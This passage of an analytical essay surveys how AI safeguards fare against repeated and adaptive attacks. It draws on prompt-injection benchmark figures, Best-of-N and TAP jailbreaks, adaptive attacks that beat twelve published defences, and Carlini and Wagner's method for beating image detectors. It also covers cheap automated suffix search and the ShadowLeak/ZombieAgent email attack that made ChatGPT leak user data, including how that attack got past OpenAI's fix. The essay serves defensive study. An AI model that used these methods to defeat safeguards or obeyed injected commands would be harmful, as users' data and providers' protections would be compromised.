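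Published tests show the same pattern. They measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an AI agent reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by Gray Swan, the security company, and VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's own report on the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for the two later models. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the success rate on one try:

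| Model | One try (%) | Number of tries | Measured success (%) | Predicted if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | Over 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3 |

The formula is roughly right for a few tries but greatly overestimates the attacker's success over many. Giving the attacker 100 tries still cut the share of attacks that Opus 4.5 resisted from about 95% to 37%. Even with Anthropic's safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 tries.

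The more recent models are far more resistant. In the Opus 5 comparison, attacks on Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, succeeded within 15 tries 16.5% of the time, about eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 scenarios with web-browsing agents. None of these tests used 2023-style suffixes to get forbidden answers from a chatbot, so they are evidence about repeated attacks in general.

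An attacker who makes enough attempts can often succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. With about 10,000 tries per request, the attack worked on most of the 400 harmful requests tested. At a limit of ten tries a day, a single account would need about 2.7 years to make that many tries on one request.

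There is also a limit to how much an attacker gains by learning from failed tries. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attack called TAP, in which a language model writes jailbreaks in plain language and refines them after each refusal. Of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and few came after the third. A cap of three tries would therefore have stopped fewer of these attacks than the simple formula suggests.

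Some attackers need to succeed more than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as reliable only if it works in all of several repeated attempts. A defence that only makes an attack unreliable can still stop someone who needs many correct answers, as in Sharma and colleagues' 50-step example.

### The precedent in image recognition

Zou and colleagues expected attackers to get past detectors because this had already happened in image recognition. Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a neural network misidentify it. When researchers failed to train networks that resisted such changes, some built detectors to flag the altered pictures instead.

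Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They tried each detector against attackers who did not know it existed, attackers who knew how it worked but not its parameters, and attackers who knew both.

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

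One detector was a separate network that judged whether a picture had been altered. It was 98% accurate on MNIST when the attacker did not know about it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner combined the image classifier and the detector into one function, G, with an extra category for altered pictures:

- For each ordinary category *i*, G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ.
- For the extra category, G(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) × max Z_F(x).

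Here Z_F gives the classifier's score for each category, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies the picture as altered. A positive Z_D makes the extra category score higher than all the others. Any picture that G puts in the wrong ordinary category therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker can run an ordinary search for one. This search succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture grew only from 2.05 to 2.31 on the researchers' measure of distance.

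The detector that did best randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the answers stayed consistent. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it had to change the pictures about five times as much. Although people still could not see the changes, Carlini and Wagner considered this the only method they had not completely broken. SmoothLLM uses a similar idea, randomly altering copies of a prompt.

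The comparison with text is limited because text is harder to search than images. That difficulty helped perplexity filters do better than researchers expected in 2023. For some years it was unclear whether defences for language models would fail in the same way as image defences.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports the broadest test. The 14 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, attackers' reported success rates had been near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Nasr and Carlini had also worked on the July 2023 paper.

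The automated attacks all followed the same cycle, in which software proposed attack texts, scored them by how the defended system responded, and used the best ones to propose more. In some experiments a language model suggested changes to the texts, and in others the researchers trained a model to write attacks. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For eight of the defences, they used AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent reads material with hidden commands. They compared a fixed attack text that came with the test and an attack that adapted to each defence. The fixed text is much like a copied string. These are some of the results, with success rates in per cent:

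| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 47 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 |

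Spotlighting marks parts of the text so the model can tell trusted instructions from other material. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. The other four are classifiers that look for hidden commands.

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed text completely, so anyone who tested only that text would have concluded that both defences worked. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard 71% of the time and MELON 89% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed text never worked, even without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. The median number of queries excludes scenarios in which the attack had not succeeded after 800 queries, so it somewhat understates how many the attack needed.

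Two of the other defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. GCG got past it 96% of the time, and a trained attack model did so 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers, from a team that included Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, trains a model to stop itself from producing harmful text. The trained attack model got past it every time.

The researchers used GCG against only one defence, RPO. They found this kind of search unreliable and generally recommended methods that work with ordinary text. Most of the successful attacks they printed read like office notices or instructions, unlike the 2023 strings. A company that made GCG suffixes useless would therefore still face attackers who could switch to readable text.

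The contest participants did even better than the software. In each of the 29 scenarios that both tried, at least one person succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario, while the software had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues considered detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which is also the strongest argument for a blocklist. But detectors interfered more with ordinary use. With Protect AI's detector in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

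### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind found a similar gap between old and new attacks when it tested its own model. Shi and colleagues hid commands in calendar entries as well as in the emails described earlier. They used these attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore such commands and carry on with the user's request.

The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attack texts made for Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92% of the time on the older model but worked only 18% of the time on the new one. The researchers wrote that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had stopped there. When they made new attack texts for Gemini 2.5, one method succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. The 18% and 94.6% figures come from different sets of scenarios, so they can be compared only roughly.

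How much the training helped depended on the type of attack. These are the success rates in per cent for the best attack text each method found:

| Method | Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search, which assembles random-looking tokens | Email | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6 | 0 |
| Actor Critic, which writes readable text | Email | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8 | 59.6 |
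| TAP, which also writes readable text | Email | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| TAP | Calendar | 100 | 94.6 |

Beam Search, the closest of the three to GCG, almost stopped working even though the attacker could search for new strings. Training against many attacks protected against strings that nobody had yet made, which an exact-string block cannot do. But the success of TAP shows that this protection was weaker against readable text.

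Shi and colleagues also used these three methods to test eight defences around Gemini 2.0. Attacks made with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks made without it in 16 of the 24 combinations. They did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the search misleading signals without making the model safer. A company that tests only with adaptive attacks can therefore also overestimate a defence, and should try older attacks too.

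When the researchers followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate against Gemini in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.0 had been 10.8%. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example with an airline. The researchers also suspected that the warning suited their simple test and might be less effective against a more complicated attack.

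### How realistic are these attackers?

Such tests can give an attacker more help than a ChatGPT user gets. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* received the detectors' confidence scores, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close. Contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. An attacker using a commercial chatbot usually sees only an answer, a refusal or an error. Google's tests also left out the safeguards its products add around Gemini.

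Nasr and colleagues also used computing power freely and assumed that an attacker could do the same, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They pointed out that security researchers normally assume this, and also that the attacker knows the defence's design. In their view, a defence offers no real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

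That standard is sensible for a defence that claims to solve the problem, but it is less useful for judging a blocklist, which only has to justify the small effort of adding a string. Most people who would have copied a string from a newspaper will not run an attack that takes a day of computing.

The query counts weaken the objection about effort. Across all the defences and models on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. If a provider banned accounts after five failures, an attacker would need between three and 22 accounts to make that many queries, which is inconvenient but possible for someone determined. The attack would be harder without the detectors' scores, but neither study measured how much harder.

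Anthropic's latest classifiers are the best counterexample so far. In 198,000 attempts, people found one serious weakness, though they had no access to the classifiers' parameters or scores. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test Anthropic's system, and its results do not measure every commercial defence. They do show that a defence's success against a fixed set of old attacks is very weak evidence that it will withstand new ones.

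### What does a new string cost?

GCG requires a lot of computation for each string. In its usual form, it takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each step, which adds up to 256,000 tests for a 20-token suffix. These tests run on the attacker's own hardware, so no company can count them.

Attacking a hosted model directly can also be cheap. Shi and colleagues estimated that two of their methods could produce a highly successful attack text for less than $10 against Gemini 2.0 Flash without its additional safeguards.

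*Claudini* (2026) showed that AI systems could improve the methods used to search for attack strings. It gave coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, a library of more than 30 existing methods and a fixed computing budget. In each run, an agent wrote a new version of a method, tested it, read the results and tried again, about 100 times. The agent wrote the search software rather than the attack strings themselves.

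One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that other developers can use to screen messages. The agents developed their methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested those methods on 40 others. The best existing method made the safeguard label 47.5% of these requests as safe. The agents' best methods from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%. The exact percentages are uncertain with only 40 requests, but both methods did clearly better than the existing ones.

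The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist hidden commands. The agents had developed their methods on three smaller, unrelated models, but their best method still succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best existing method, after careful tuning, succeeded on 82%.

Each attack on the safeguard was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A high-end AI chip can do very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one search would take about 12 minutes. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the search would cost about 60 cents. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of developing the methods, but the researchers have released them, so later users do not have to develop them again.

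These methods for finding strings need full access to the target model's parameters, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release for their main chatbots. The researchers did not test whether the strings also worked on those chatbots, and other studies found that ordinary GCG strings rarely transfer to the newest ones. The immediate risk is to businesses that use a downloadable model as their filter, because an attacker can use that model directly to search for strings that work against it, as Kolter's group did with Llama Guard.

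The agents also showed little originality, and most of their progress came from combining and adjusting published methods. Without the library, the best agent's search did much worse. The result is still bad news for anyone who relies on new strings being hard to make, because much better search methods could be built from published parts.

### A patch for a repeated word

Other narrow fixes to ChatGPT have had the same weakness. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that ChatGPT sometimes revealed text from its training data when a user asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It would repeat the word several hundred times and then begin to write something else. Much of this was nonsense, but a small fraction was memorised text, reproduced exactly.

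The researchers proposed that the repetition made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and return to predicting text as it had in its first stage of training. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on this work, ChatGPT produced training data 150 times as often under the attack as in normal use.

In late 2023, OpenAI restricted requests to repeat a word forever. This was broader than blocking one string, because an attacker could not evade it just by choosing a different word. It also barely affected ordinary users, since few people need a word repeated endlessly. But the restriction could not remove memorised text from the model's parameters, so an attacker could still extract that text by finding another way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour.

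As with adversarial suffixes, later training had covered up something the model learned earlier, and an odd input got past that training. OpenAI could block the input quickly, but removing the underlying problem would have meant changing the model.

### A data leak that came back

A more recent case shows how long such a fix can last. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) described how to steal information from ChatGPT when it had access to a user's Gmail account. The attacker sent an email with hidden commands that made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open it, which sent the data to the attacker. The user did not have to click on anything.

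Radware, a security company, had reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the flaw, according to a press release reposted by CIO Influence. Radware published its account on 18 September, so this time the chatbot's provider had three months' notice instead of a few days.

OpenAI's fix stopped Radware's original attack whatever words the attacker used in the email. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reported that ChatGPT would now open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, without adding anything.

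On 8 January 2026, about four months after the fix, Radware announced that it had revived the leak under the name ZombieAgent. The attacker now supplied complete addresses, so ChatGPT did not have to alter them. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a copy of a press report, said the change took only "modest effort". Radware sells security products and has an interest in dramatic findings, but its explanation is convincing because the new version fully complied with OpenAI's rule.

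OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening most links that came from emails, according to *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The new rule covers ready-made links as well as altered ones. It does not stop ChatGPT from treating text in an email as a command, so an attacker who found a different way to send the data out could try again.
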